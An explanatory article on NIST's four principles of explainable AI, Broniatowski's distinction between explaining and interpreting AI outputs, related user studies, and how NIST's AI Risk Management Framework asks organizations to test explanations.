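# Measuring explainability and interpretability against NIST's four principles of explainable AI

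## What are NIST's four principles of explainable AI?

In September 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed four principles for explainable artificial intelligence, meaning AI systems that give reasons for what they do. Such a system gives an explanation, its audience understands it, the explanation accurately describes how the system works, and the system stays within its knowledge limits. Staying within those limits means answering only under the conditions the system was designed for, and only when it is confident enough.

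Explainable AI is research that tries to build AI systems whose decisions can be explained. In most modern AI, a training procedure adjusts thousands or billions of numbers until the outputs fit past data. Developers do not write the rules for, say, approving a loan, and nobody can simply read the reason for a decision from the numbers. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NIST IR 8312), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) give medical diagnosis, lending and jail sentences as examples of decisions to which AI now contributes. They also cite laws that require information about the reasoning behind a decision, including the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and Article 13 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.

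NIST is a measurement institute that Congress founded in 1901, when American industry had a poorer measurement infrastructure than its British and German rivals. NIST (2009) still lists measurement science, traceability and standards as its core competencies. It belongs to the Department of Commerce and describes itself as a non-regulatory agency. It cannot fine a company for a bad explanation, and ignoring the four principles is not in itself illegal. *AI Standards Update* (Inside Global Tech, 2020) connects the first draft of the principles with a presidential order of February 2019, which directed NIST to plan for technical standards that would support public trust in AI. NIST's authors wrote that the field needed a principled way to characterize a good explanation, so that researchers could begin to measure its parts.

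### From draft to final report

NIST published the draft in August 2020 and took comments until October 15. In the accompanying news release, Jonathon Phillips, the electronic engineer who led the project, said, "I don't think we know yet what the right benchmarks are for explainability." NIST's *Comments Received on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* includes replies from technology companies such as the business-software firm Workday, a trade association, nonprofits and Picatinny Arsenal.

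Industry complained mostly about scope. Both Google (2020) and the Information Technology Industry Council, or ITI (2020), read the draft as assuming that every AI system must be explainable. Google cited film recommenders as a counterexample, since users can scroll past a bad suggestion without caring why it appeared. ITI cited an app that turns a profile picture into a Renaissance portrait. Neither disputed that loan and mortgage decisions are different. Google particularly objected to requiring reasons for "all outputs". For a deep neural network, a model made of many layers of simple computing units, it may be impossible to explain fully how it produced a given output. Google argued that a general account of the system's design, limits and proper uses can sometimes serve people better.

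In January 2021 NIST followed up with a three-day online workshop, for which NIST recorded 920 registrations and 563 attendees. Panelists stressed the need to know who is explaining what to whom, and participants asked for a common taxonomy. NIST undertook to revise the draft in light of the comments and the workshop. The final report appeared that September, with these changes among others:

| | Draft, August 2020 | Final, September 2021 |
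|---|---|---|
| What the system explains | "All outputs" | "Outputs and/or processes" |
| Who should understand | Individual users | The "intended consumer(s)" |
| What an accurate explanation reflects | The system's process for generating the output | The reason for the output, the system's process, or both |
| What counts as an output | The result of a query | The outcome of a task, or an action the system takes |
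| Which systems the principles cover | By implication, all AI systems | Systems that their makers intend, or have, to make explainable |

Most of these changes loosen the text. Phillips and colleagues define "process" broadly to include a system's design and workflow, its documentation and information about its data. Read literally, the final version would let a lender satisfy the explanation principle by describing how its scoring system works in general, without telling a refused applicant why she was refused. This concession addresses Google's point about neural networks but leaves the applicant worse off.

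The final definition of an output covers actions, and for automated driving, NIST gives the navigation itself as the output. In its *Comment Template for First Public Draft of Four Principles*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had pointed out that an AI agent carries out a series of actions toward a goal rather than returning one answer to one query.

NIST did not adopt some suggestions. ITI wanted it to call the four items "attributes", because policymakers tend to treat principles as settled, and to rename explanation accuracy "explanation quality". The revision also seems to have left some older wording in place, as the abstract of the final report still refers to "individual users".

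### The four definitions

Phillips and colleagues define an explanation as any evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. The **Explanation** principle requires only that a system deliver or contain one, regardless of its quality. A loan system that attaches a rationale to each approval or rejection meets the principle, even if the rationale for every rejection is "the application did not satisfy our criteria".

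A system meets the **Meaningful** principle if the intended audience understands its explanations. Whether an explanation meets this standard depends on the reader's prior knowledge and role, and can change as they gain experience with the system. In the 2020 news release, Phillips gave the example of a diagnostic system. The doctor may want only the technical grounds for a treatment, while the patient may accept less technical detail in exchange for some explanation of how the treatment affects their life. People also tend to find it easier to understand why a system did something than why it did not do something else.

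**Explanation accuracy** requires an explanation to correctly reflect the reason for the system's output or the system's process. Researchers also call this property faithfulness or fidelity. Without this requirement, a fluent and reassuring explanation unrelated to the system's computation would satisfy the first two principles.

The **Knowledge Limits** principle requires a system to identify cases it was not designed for, or in which its confidence is too low, and to decline to give a judgment on them, which researchers call abstention. Phillips and colleagues illustrate this with a program that sorts pictures of birds by species. If someone uploads a picture of an apple, the program should reply that it found no bird, because the apple is outside its domain. If someone uploads a blurred photograph of a bird, the program can detect the bird, but its confidence in the most likely species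 falls below an internal threshold, so it should report that the image is too poor for an identification.

A system must give an explanation to count as explainable at all. Phillips and colleagues treat the other three principles, meaningfulness, explanation accuracy and knowledge limits, as properties of that explanation. Knowledge limits fits this description only loosely, because its definition is about when a system operates. A bird classifier could meet it by silently declining to classify any picture of an apple. The refusal becomes an explanation when the classifier returns a message such as "no bird found", which is both the answer and the reason for it. Commenters at the Future of Life Institute thought knowledge limits was perhaps the most important of the four principles, and one that other discussions of explainable AI often neglect.

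Meaningfulness and accuracy can conflict. In NIST's example, a neuroscientist explains a finding to a colleague in full technical detail, to an undergraduate in outline, and to friends in another way. Google had illustrated the conflict with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights (the adjustable numbers inside it). It said that no human could understand an explanation that correctly reflected how all those weights interact, and that producing one for each output would take too much computation. Microsoft (2020) added that a metric for explanation accuracy would work only within a very narrow context, and that universal metrics were impractical.

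The final report responds to these objections with flexibility. It accepts simple explanations for some audiences and does not require metrics for accuracy to be universal or absolute. This is sensible, but someone then has to decide how much an explanation can leave out before it becomes inaccurate, and the report has no rule for that.

### Explanation accuracy and decision accuracy

Phillips and colleagues insist on keeping explanation accuracy apart from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's output is right. A made-up loan shows how the two come apart. A lender's model approves an application and gives the applicant's steady income as the reason. The model may in fact have relied on her income. Or it may have relied on her ZIP code, with income playing no part. She may go on to repay the loan or to default. If a repaid loan counts as a right decision, there are four cases:

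| | The model relied on income | The model relied on the ZIP code |
|---|---|---|
| **The borrower repays** | Right decision, accurate explanation | Right decision, inaccurate explanation |
| **The borrower defaults** | Wrong decision, accurate explanation | Wrong decision, inaccurate explanation |

The applicant reads the same sentence in all four cases. After a few years, the lender can use the loan's history as ground truth, a known correct answer for checking the model. The lender can then see whether the decision was right (the row), but not whether the stated reasons were the real ones (the column). A good record of decisions is therefore no evidence that the stated reasons are real, and a wrong decision does not show that they were false. Phillips and colleagues describe a similar gap in the research field, which had standard measures of decision accuracy but was still developing measures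 of explanation accuracy.

### Purposes and styles of explanation

Since no single explanation suits everybody, NIST sorts explanations by purpose (why someone wants one) and style (how the system delivers it). A developer may want to find a bug or examine the training data, while a regulator may ask whether the system meets a legal requirement. Microsoft had urged NIST to start from these questions and to clarify whether a "user" is the person who makes a decision with the system or the person affected by that decision.

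The report divides the style of an explanation into three elements: level of detail, format, and degree of interaction between person and machine. The detail can range from a single line about an overheated processor to a long technical report. The format can be text, speech, a graph, or even a siren with a distinctive pitch. Most methods of the time were declarative, meaning that the system gives a fixed explanation with no further interaction, as when a loan system always prints its rationale. In one-way interaction, a person can get different explanations by putting different queries to the system. In two-way interaction, as in a conversation, the machine can also ask what the person wants to know. To the authors' knowledge, no system offered this in 2021. Chatbots have since made it common, though the reasons they give for their outputs may still be wrong.

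A weather alert shows how an explanation's purpose determines its style. The US National Weather Service issues the message "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", in which "Take Action" is the alert and "Tornado Warning" the explanation. Phillips and colleagues approve of its brevity because many people must understand it and act quickly. They add that it would not count as highly accurate on some metrics, since it omits why forecasters issued the warning. This use of "accurate" is slightly odd, because the alert is incomplete rather than false. The reason given in the ZIP-code loan example above, by contrast, is clear and specific but wrong. Anyone measuring explanation accuracy will have to distinguish omissions from falsehoods, which the report's definition does not do.

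### Where explanations come from

Phillips and colleagues call a model self-interpretable if a person can read it directly, without a separate explanation. A decision tree, for example, sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, and anyone can follow the path to the verdict. Regression models are also self-interpretable. They multiply each feature, such as income or debt, by a fixed weight and combine the results into a score. Following one case through such a model explains the result for that case. Some researchers hold that making a model readable lowers its decision accuracy. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Phillips and colleagues cite, denies that this is generally so. She advises against unreadable models in high-stakes decisions unless one can prove that no readable model does as well.

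For everything else there are post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the fact. Many of these methods need no access to the inside of the model. They send it chosen inputs and study what comes back. A global explanation describes the model's behavior as a whole, and a local one covers a single decision or a small group of them. Four local methods come up constantly:

- LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explainer) queries the model on inputs close to the case in question, fits a simple model to the answers, and reads off how much each feature counted. With images it blacks out patches of the picture and watches how the output changes.
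- SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows from game theory. It treats the features as players in a cooperative game and the model's output as the payoff, and gives each feature its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join.
- Saliency maps color each pixel of an image according to how much it contributed to the classification. Grad-CAM, a popular version, works on any convolutional network, a common type of image model.
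- A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input that would have led to a different decision, ideally one as close as possible to the original. A refused applicant might learn that she would have got the loan with $3,000 less debt. It need not reveal anything about the model's inner workings, which makes it attractive to companies with trade secrets.

LIME, SHAP and saliency maps are feature attribution methods, which score each input feature for its part in the output. Explanation accuracy poses little difficulty for a small decision tree because the model is its own explanation, so the concern is whether a reader can follow it. A post-hoc method produces a separate explanation of the model, and that explanation can be wrong.

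### A roadmap for measurement

Phillips and colleagues survey existing ways to evaluate meaningfulness and explanation accuracy without choosing among them, and they leave out tests of knowledge limits because they knew of little work on the subject. They do not set a score that a system must reach. They also apply the same principles to people, and find that people's explanations of their own judgments are largely unreliable.

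ITI had asked for a plain statement that nobody should yet use the principles to test or certify products, because they were not quantifiable and might create unwarranted confidence in a product. On its project page, *AI Research* (2020), NIST announced that it intended to develop a "metrologist's guide" to AI systems, metrology being the science of measurement. It has since stopped updating the page. The final report describes the principles more modestly, as a "roadmap for future measurement and evaluation activities".

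## Why does NIST's psychology report separate interpreting an output from explaining it?

Computer scientists often use "explainable" and "interpretable" interchangeably. In April 2021, five months before the final version of the four principles, NIST published a companion report, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, in which Broniatowski (2021) draws on experimental psychology to argue that explainability and interpretability are different requirements. An explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output. An interpretation gives the output's meaning to someone who has to act on it. One judges an explanation by comparing it with the implementation, meaning the code and numbers that ran, and an interpretation by whether it serves the purpose for which people use the system.

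Broniatowski's simplest example is a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software has detected an irregular flow of fuel, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. A driver can act on the interpretation without knowing anything about fuel flow.

In their four principles, Phillips and colleagues use the word "explanation" for both interpretation and explanation. Their Meaningful principle is closest to Broniatowski's interpretability, and their Explanation Accuracy principle falls under explainability. NIST's later AI Risk Management Framework defines the two terms much as Broniatowski does.

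### One piece of advice, explained and interpreted

Suppose a program advises doctors on whether to prescribe antibiotics for a respiratory infection. Antibiotics work against bacteria but not viruses. The program uses logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the symptoms, s, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). A sum of −2.5, for instance, gives about 7.6%. In Broniatowski's example, the probability of a bacterial illness is between 5% and 10%, and the program advises against both antibiotics and further tests.

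An explanation of this advice lists only the weights, the patient's symptoms (fever, swollen lymph nodes, a runny nose and so on) and the arithmetic that leads to 5–10%. An interpretation of the same advice starts from what doctors and patients care about. The doctor learns from it that antibiotics have virtually no chance of helping and could cause uncomfortable side effects, and that needless use could harm other people by promoting resistance.

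But interpreting 5–10% as "virtually no chance" is a medical judgment. Broniatowski notes that an expert might still prescribe for a patient who is especially susceptible to bacterial infection, reasoning that it is better to be safe than sorry. That doctor interprets the same number as "some chance". The regression does not show which interpretation is right, so whoever writes the interpretation can push the decision either way without changing any number in the explanation.

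An interpretation can also make sense to its readers but be wrong about how the algorithm reached its output. Broniatowski imagines an algorithm that recommends rejecting a rental applicant, with the interpretation that she has no rental history, which she can act on. In his example, the algorithm did use the length of her rental history. If it had used her ZIP code instead, the same interpretation would still make sense to her and the landlord, but she would try to fix the wrong thing. An interpretation that states a reason therefore also needs a check for explanation accuracy, which Broniatowski's definition does not include.

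### Fuzzy-trace theory

Broniatowski takes the distinction from fuzzy-trace theory, an account of memory and decision-making that the psychologist Valerie Reyna developed. According to the theory, people form several mental representations of a piece of information. The most exact is the verbatim representation, such as "a 3% chance of rain". The others are gists, which capture what the information means to that person, such as "essentially no chance of rain". People encode the gists in parallel with the verbatim representation, rather than working them out from it.

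Gists vary in precision. The least precise are categorical and often distinguish only "some" from "none". Ordinal gists rank things as more or less. When people decide, they prefer the least precise gist that still separates their options. If both options fall into the same category, they turn to an ordinal gist, and if that fails too, to exact numbers. They then judge which option is better using values stored in long-term memory, for example that a dry day at the beach is fun and a wet one is not.

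Experts rely on gist more than novices do, at least in their own field. Broniatowski cites NASA engineers who sort decisions about cargo launches into "costly" and "costless". Fuzzy-trace theory treats educated intuition as the more advanced way of thinking, and an experienced physician can choose the right treatment despite getting the probabilities wrong. This conflicts with the older and better-known research tradition on heuristics and biases, which treats intuition mainly as a source of error. Broniatowski says fuzzy-trace theory predicts people's choices better than cumulative prospect theory, the leading model in that tradition. He is not a neutral judge, since he and Reyna developed a formal version of fuzzy-trace theory.

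### Choosing among four classifiers

To illustrate gist reasoning, Broniatowski invents four classifiers that a social media platform might use to find and automatically remove malicious accounts. They are named after standard types of model, but how those models work does not matter here.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.7% | 85.9% | 61.7% | 0.718 |
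| Support vector machine | 73.2% | 100% | 71.6% | 0.834 |
| k-nearest neighbors | 52.4% | 83.4% | 63.7% | 0.722 |
| Naive Bayes | 26.7% | 56.3% | 89.7% | 0.692 |

Accuracy here means decision accuracy, the share of all accounts that the model classifies correctly. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious accounts that the model flags. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

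A computer scientist would start with a categorical gist. With two equally common classes, guessing is right half the time, so k-nearest neighbors, at 52.4%, has essentially no accuracy and is ruled out. Naive Bayes is right only 26.7% of the time, and a novice would rank it last. The computer scientist would notice that swapping its two labels would make it right 73.3% of the time, so it has some accuracy. The computer scientist would then use an ordinal gist to rank logistic regression first for accuracy. But Naive Bayes has better recall and worse precision than logistic regression, so a simple ranking cannot settle the choice on all measures. Someone who relied on exact numbers would compare F1 scores and pick the support vector machine.

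The expert instead considers the purpose of the task. Removing an innocent person's account is worse than missing a malicious one, so precision matters most. The support vector machine has perfect precision, but an experienced modeler finds that suspicious because it may indicate an implementation error. The expert therefore picks logistic regression.

The example has several flaws. Broniatowski suggests that a model might reach perfect precision by classifying only a few cases correctly, but the one in his example catches 71.6% of malicious accounts. He calls the F1 scores of Naive Bayes and logistic regression equal, although his table lists them as 0.692 and 0.718. The Naive Bayes row is also impossible, because a model with that precision and recall must be right more than half the time, whatever the mix of accounts, so swapping its labels would make it worse. A reader who goes straight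 to the gist will miss these problems. Results that seem "too good to be true" are a reason to test the support vector machine on fresh data rather than discard it.

### Different readers, different levels

People also differ in how much detail they can use and how much they want. Numeracy, or mathematical ability, helps them understand percentages and fractions. People with a high need for cognition, a personality trait defined as a preference for mental effort, are more likely to give consistent answers when an experimenter words a risky choice in different ways. Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of interpretability or explainability can apply to all humans. Researchers may be able to develop a measure for each intended audience once they know how these skills and traits vary within it. A good score from a panel of data scientists would therefore be weak evidence of how well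 a system would score with loan applicants.

Broniatowski finds a parallel in engineering. Jens Rasmussen, who studied how technical experts reason about complex systems such as nuclear power plants, described such systems at several levels of abstraction. Broniatowski applies the scheme to a loan system:

| Level | In the loan system |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Recommending loans |
| Abstract function | Determining a credit score |
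| General function | Running a deep neural network |
| Physical function | Computation |
| Physical form | The workstation and data storage |

Asking how the system determines credit scores leads down the table, to the neural network it runs, while asking why it determines them leads up, to the goal of recommending loans. A developer looking for a bug needs to go down, while an applicant or a regulator usually needs to go up. Broniatowski infers that a system that is more interpretable to people without data-science training may be less explainable to them, and vice versa.

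He also finds that the feature attribution methods LIME and SHAP meet neither need by themselves. The user still has to work out the mechanism behind their scores and what the scores mean for the decision.

### Do users tell the two apart?

Limited evidence suggests that people distinguish interpreting an output from explaining it. In *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski (2020) had 43 people try prototype tools for building machine learning models and fill in a long questionnaire. The researchers ran a factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike. Making sense of the results and explaining how the system generated them formed separate factors, with a correlation of 0.33, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. One question, about explaining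 the reasoning behind the model's predictions, belonged to both. With 39 questions and 43 respondents, the groupings could easily change in a new sample, and the researchers acknowledge that theirs was small.

Gleaves and Broniatowski (2024), in *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*, adapted the questionnaire into three scales of six statements each, covering interpretability, explainability and whether the tool gave people new insights. A typical interpretability item is "The system's results make sense to me", and a typical explainability item is "I can explain how the system generated its output". Half the items on each scale are negative versions of the other half. Among 205 online workers, ratings of interpretability and explainability were again somewhat correlated. More numerate people gave higher interpretability ratings, but the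 researchers found no significant link between numeracy and explainability ratings after controlling for mathematical self-confidence. This fits the idea that the two qualities are separate but doesn't prove it, because one link can be significant and the other just miss significance without any real difference between the two links.

The same experiment tested whether gist helps. All participants used a tool for spotting coordinated misinformation campaigns and read how it calculates its statistics. Half also read a tutorial on what the statistics mean, and this group was better at distinguishing between a link from a clear campaign and a link with no signs of one. But the tutorial also explained why a high score suggests a campaign, which the other group wasn't told. This extra information may account for the improvement as much as the gist format does.

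### A test with clinicians

*Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, a set of slides by Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues posted around June 2025, describes a more direct test. Medical students, residents and senior physicians will read about hypothetical emergency-room patients and decide whether to prescribe antibiotics. They will get advice from either a logistic regression or a decision tree. Both models come from an earlier study of adults with uncomplicated respiratory infections at Tan Tock Seng Hospital. That study's ground truth is an inference from nasal swabs and a blood marker of inflammation, which it used to class infections as viral or possibly bacterial.

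The design has seven conditions. A control group sees no model. The other six groups each get one of the two models with one of three descriptions: a verbatim account, a gist from a computer-science perspective, or a gist from a clinical perspective. Everyone judges eight cases in random order. Each case combines three yes-or-no answers to whether antibiotics should be withheld: the medical guideline's, the model's, and that of a physician who goes by the gist. The eight cases cover every combination. The three answers are not all the same in six cases, so a participant's choices should show which answer influences that participant most.

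Participants will rate how well they can interpret and explain the model's output. The slides report Cronbach's alpha values of 0.90 and 0.94, where alpha measures how consistently people answer the items on a scale and 1 is the maximum. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and the team points out that self-ratings cannot reveal a misinterpretation or an incorrect explanation. So it will also record how often participants' decisions match the model's advice, and how strongly they endorse gist statements about the model's input, operation and output.

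Earlier studies of prescribing give some reason to expect that gist endorsement will work. In *Gist Representations and Decision-Making Processes Affecting Antibiotic Prescribing for Children*, pediatric clinicians considered hypothetical ear infections. Their agreement with gists such as "antibiotics might not help but can hurt" predicted what they would do, and more experienced clinicians were less likely to hedge by waiting. One Health Trust (2017) describes a study that compared survey answers from 69 emergency clinicians with 17 months of actual prescribing. Those who worried about side effects and resistance prescribed less.

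Agreement with the model is a more doubtful measure. The team assumes that people will agree with a model more often when they find it interpretable and explainable, but also expects people with a weaker grasp of the gist to defer to it more, even when it is wrong. A high rate of agreement could therefore indicate good understanding or very little.

The team expects experienced clinicians to rely on gist and to be swayed less by the model. The slides contain no data on any of these predictions and list a pilot as a next step, and no results appear to have been published since. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a related study of nearly 800 people. Fluent explanations from an AI dermatology tool made laypeople trust its verdict whether or not it was right, and the effect was much weaker among people with clinical training.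 The study shows that training protects people, but it doesn't show that gist is the reason.

### Rival accounts of explanation

Much research on explainable AI starts from the idea that an explanation is a causal story. Tim Miller, whose work Broniatowski discusses, holds that explanations are also contrastive, meaning that they answer why one thing happened rather than another. Robert Hoffman and Gary Klein also relate explanation to causal inference, and emphasize that people use causal explanations to predict what will happen next. Broniatowski accepts much of this as an account of explanations, but replies that people still have to interpret a causal story before they can make a decision. Jurors, for example, build a story out of the evidence and then have to match it to a verdict.

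Contrastive explanations are harder for Broniatowski to accommodate than this reply suggests. For example, a refused applicant might be given the counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan with $3,000 less debt. That is a claim about the model's behavior, and anyone with access to the model can check it by entering the lower figure. She also learns from it what to do next, so the same sentence is both an explanation and an interpretation. Hoffman and colleagues, whom Broniatowski quotes in a footnote, hold that whether a statement is an explanation depends on the listener's knowledge, context and intention, whereas Broniatowski defines explanations as independent of context. His distinction works better as a pair of standards for judging a statement, which can pass one and fail the other, than as a way to sort statements into two kinds.

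Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, offer a more exact rival. Their theory concerns how people read saliency maps. A viewer starts by assuming that the AI sees things as they do. They then compare the map with the one they would have drawn themselves, and update their belief by Bayes' rule:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

Here x is the image, e is the saliency map, and c is a label the AI may have chosen. P(c | x) is the viewer's belief before seeing the map, and the sum runs over all the candidate labels c′. The term p(e | c, x) increases as the map more closely resembles what the viewer would have highlighted for that label. Yang and colleagues set it to λ exp[−λ(1 − s)], where s is the similarity between the two maps and λ determines how quickly the term shrinks as they diverge. Suppose a viewer thinks there is an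 80% chance that the AI labeled a picture "toaster" and a 20% chance that it chose "quill". If the map is eight times as likely under "quill" as under "toaster", the viewer's belief in "quill" rises to (8 × 0.2)/(8 × 0.2 + 0.8), or about 67%.

To test this, Yang and colleagues showed people 89 images and asked which of two labels an image classifier had chosen. Without maps, participants picked the true label 73% of the time, although the classifier had mislabeled 59 of the images. Maps made predictions about 14 percentage points more accurate when the classifier was wrong, and slightly less accurate when it was right. The researchers also had other participants mark the regions they considered important for each label, and used these drawings to calculate what the theory predicted viewers would conclude. Across images, these predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with people's answers. Some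 of that fit comes from the starting beliefs, which the researchers took from the group that saw no maps, but a version of the theory with only those beliefs did significantly worse.

Fuzzy-trace theory, as Broniatowski applies it to AI, has no comparable formula for predicting how a person will read a given explanation. But Yang and colleagues tested only whether people could predict the AI's label, which researchers call simulatability, not whether they could make a good decision with it. They also compared their model only with altered versions of itself, not with a gist account, so we can't tell from the experiment which theory is better. The experiment does raise a problem for measuring explanation accuracy alone. Viewers judge a map by their own idea of what matters in the picture, so even an accurate map can mislead them.

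### Cynthia Rudin's use of "interpretable"

Rudin, who argues for readable models in high-stakes decisions, uses the same two words differently. She calls a model interpretable if its form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects what is known about the subject. She uses "explainable" when a second, post-hoc model is built to account for an unreadable one. A small decision tree is therefore interpretable in Rudin's sense. In Broniatowski's terms, the tree is explainable because a reader can follow its mechanism, but it is interpretable only if the reader also understands what its output means for the decision.

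The disagreement goes beyond vocabulary, because Broniatowski doubts that simple models are meaningful to most people. He describes a readable model that predicted lower risk for pneumonia patients if they had asthma. It did so because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment improved their chances. A data scientist can easily read the effect of asthma off such a model, but it takes medical knowledge to see that treating these patients as low-risk would be dangerous.

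## What does NIST's risk framework ask organizations to test?

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide for organizations that design, build, deploy or use AI systems. It divides risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organization sets its policies and assigns responsibilities. Under Map, it works out what a system is for and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests the system before deployment and regularly afterwards, and under Manage, it acts on the results. Each function consists of numbered outcomes, such as Measure 2.9, and an organization may choose which to pursue.

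"Explainable and interpretable" is one of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", and interpretability as the meaning of AI systems' output "in the context of their designed functional purposes". The distinction comes from Broniatowski's psychology report for NIST. NIST adds that explainability can show how a system made a decision, while interpretability can show why the system made it and what it means to the user.

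The shorthand blurs the distinction. Applicants who ask why they were refused a loan usually want to know which facts the model used, and those facts are part of the mechanism. NIST suggests addressing risks to interpretability by describing why a system made a particular prediction. A tester who treats "we refused you because of your short credit history" as a matter of interpretability may check only whether applicants understand it, not whether it is true. NIST also assumes that people perceive risk because they cannot make sense of a system's output, but a clear, false explanation would make a system seem less risky without making it safer.

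### Measure 2.9 and its suggested actions

Measure 2.9 is the outcome that deals with explanations. It states that "the AI model is explained, validated, and documented" and that "AI system output is interpreted within its context", which the organization identified under Map. Both are meant "to inform responsible use and governance". The wording does not specify who should receive the explanation or require the explanation to be accurate.

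The details are in the Playbook, an online companion with suggestions for each outcome, which is also voluntary. Its page on this function, NIST's *Measure*, lists eleven actions for Measure 2.9. NIST does not assign them to its four principles of explainable AI, but ten of them bear on at least one:

| Suggested action | Principle |
|---|---|
| Verify that development yields explainable models, post-hoc explanations and audit logs | Explanation |
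| Document the model's type, features, training method, data, proposed uses and decision thresholds | Explanation |
| Use model cards (short standard descriptions of a model) and similar tools to record explanatory and validation information | Explanation |
| Before deployment, ask users and affected people whether explanations are accurate, clear and understandable | Meaningful |
| Test the quality of explanations with end users and other groups | Meaningful |
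| Explain the system by several methods, and test the explanations for fidelity, consistency, robustness and interpretability | Explanation accuracy, Meaningful |
| Assess explanations for fidelity, ambiguity, interpretability, interactivity, consistency and resistance to manipulation | Explanation accuracy, Meaningful |
| Where possible, use models that people can read directly | Explanation accuracy |
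| Secure the development process against outsiders who might game the explanations | Explanation accuracy |
| Test whether the model changes over time | Explanation accuracy |
| Report performance and error rates for demographic groups and other segments | None |

The three actions under Explanation establish only that explanations and records exist. That is enough for a principle that sets no standard of quality.

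NIST relies mainly on asking people to assess whether explanations are meaningful. Under Measure 2.8, on transparency, it suggests testing explanations with operators, end users, decision makers and the people the decisions are about. Under Measure 2.2, the people in such evaluations should represent the relevant population.

The action before deployment also has organizations ask users and affected people whether the explanations are accurate. This is a flaw because most of them have no way to know, so their answers show only whether the explanations seem accurate. NIST's reading list for Measure 2.9 includes a 2020 paper by Zana Buçinca and colleagues whose title warns that subjective measures can mislead in evaluations of explainable AI.

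Explanation accuracy has the most entries, but only two of the five name properties to test. Fidelity, another word for explanation accuracy, comes first in both and can be local (for a single decision) or global (for the whole model). NIST does not define consistency or robustness here, but consistency usually means that similar cases get similar explanations, and robustness that trivial changes to the input do not overturn them. Neither property guarantees accuracy, since a lender's system could consistently give "steady income" as the reason for every approval, whatever the model relied on. NIST acknowledges that explanations "may not accurately summarize complex systems", but it does not describe how to measure fidelity or what to compare an explanation with.

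The other three actions make an inaccurate explanation less likely, but they do not detect one. A readable model needs no separate explanation. NIST's examples include decision trees, rule-based models and generalized additive models, which add up an effect for each feature. Securing the development process protects explanations from manipulation. The reading list includes a paper by Dylan Slack and colleagues on fooling LIME and SHAP, the two feature attribution methods. Testing for changes matters because an accurate explanation may become inaccurate when the developer retrains the model.

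The last action in the table measures decision accuracy, not the quality of explanations.

NIST also lists four questions for an organization to answer in writing:

- What level of explainability or interpretability does the system's purpose require?
- How often should someone check that the AI is still accurate, unbiased and explainable, and what are the checks?
- How has the organization documented where its data came from and what it did to them?
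- What can outsiders find out about the system's design, operation and limitations?

The first question relates to meaningfulness. The last two relate to the Explanation principle, since NIST counts a description of a system's process as an explanation, and the last also touches on knowledge limits. The second could cover all four principles, depending on which checks the organization chooses. But "accurate" in that question describes the AI, and none of the questions calls for evidence that the AI's explanations are accurate.

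Under Measure 2.7, on security, NIST also asks how an organization will ensure some explainability when a third party created the AI. A bank that buys its scoring model may only be able to send inputs to the model and compare the outputs with the vendor's explanations.

### Where knowledge limits appear

No action under Measure 2.9 tests whether a system detects cases it should not handle. NIST deals with this under Map 2.2, where an organization documents the system's "knowledge limits" and how people may use and oversee its output. The documentation should provide "sufficient information to assist relevant AI actors when making decisions and taking subsequent actions". AI actors are the people and organizations that play an active part in the system's life cycle.

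The Playbook's page for NIST's *Map* function lists six suggested actions for Map 2.2. Only one, documenting the settings and conditions outside the system's intended use, is directly about knowledge limits. Three concern the people who work with the system, including whether they correctly understand its output. The other two involve recording the system's dependencies on other data and systems and its connections to outside networks. NIST adds that testing should confirm and refine the limits, but it does not describe a test.

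Documenting a system's limits does not ensure that the system stays within them. The developer of NIST's bird classifier could satisfy Map 2.2 by writing "for photographs of birds only" in the manual, even if the program labeled apples as robins. The Knowledge Limits principle requires the program itself to decline to classify an image that falls outside its limits.

Measure 2.6, on safety, comes closer than Measure 2.9 to testing knowledge limits, because it includes a demonstration that the system "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". But a system can fail safely without abstaining, for instance because a person reviews every output. Knowledge limits is therefore the least covered of the four principles, and an organization that uses only Measure 2.9 will hardly test it.

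### Metrics and thresholds

Measure 2.9 and Map 2.2 contain no metric formulas, minimum scores or pass/fail criteria. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and "precise threshold values" to human judgment, and it does not prescribe how much risk an organization may accept. The Playbook suggests that organizations define their own acceptable limits. Two lenders could therefore both truthfully report that they had tested fidelity, even if one required its explanations to predict the model's decision correctly in 95% of cases and the other required only 70%.

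NIST has good reasons for this restraint. It points to a lack of consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure trustworthiness, and warns that people can oversimplify or game the measurements they use. A fidelity score designed for a credit model might make no sense for a chatbot. Microsoft made a similar objection to universal metrics in 2020. But the restraint also means that organizations' results are not comparable. Customers learn almost nothing about the quality of a company's explanations from its announcement that it follows the framework.

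### What happens when nobody can measure a characteristic

Under Measure 1.1, organizations choose metrics for the most significant risks first and document any risks or characteristics "that will not – or cannot – be measured". In the Playbook, NIST adds that organizations should use this record to justify the decision not to measure, and should also list the metrics they considered but did not use.

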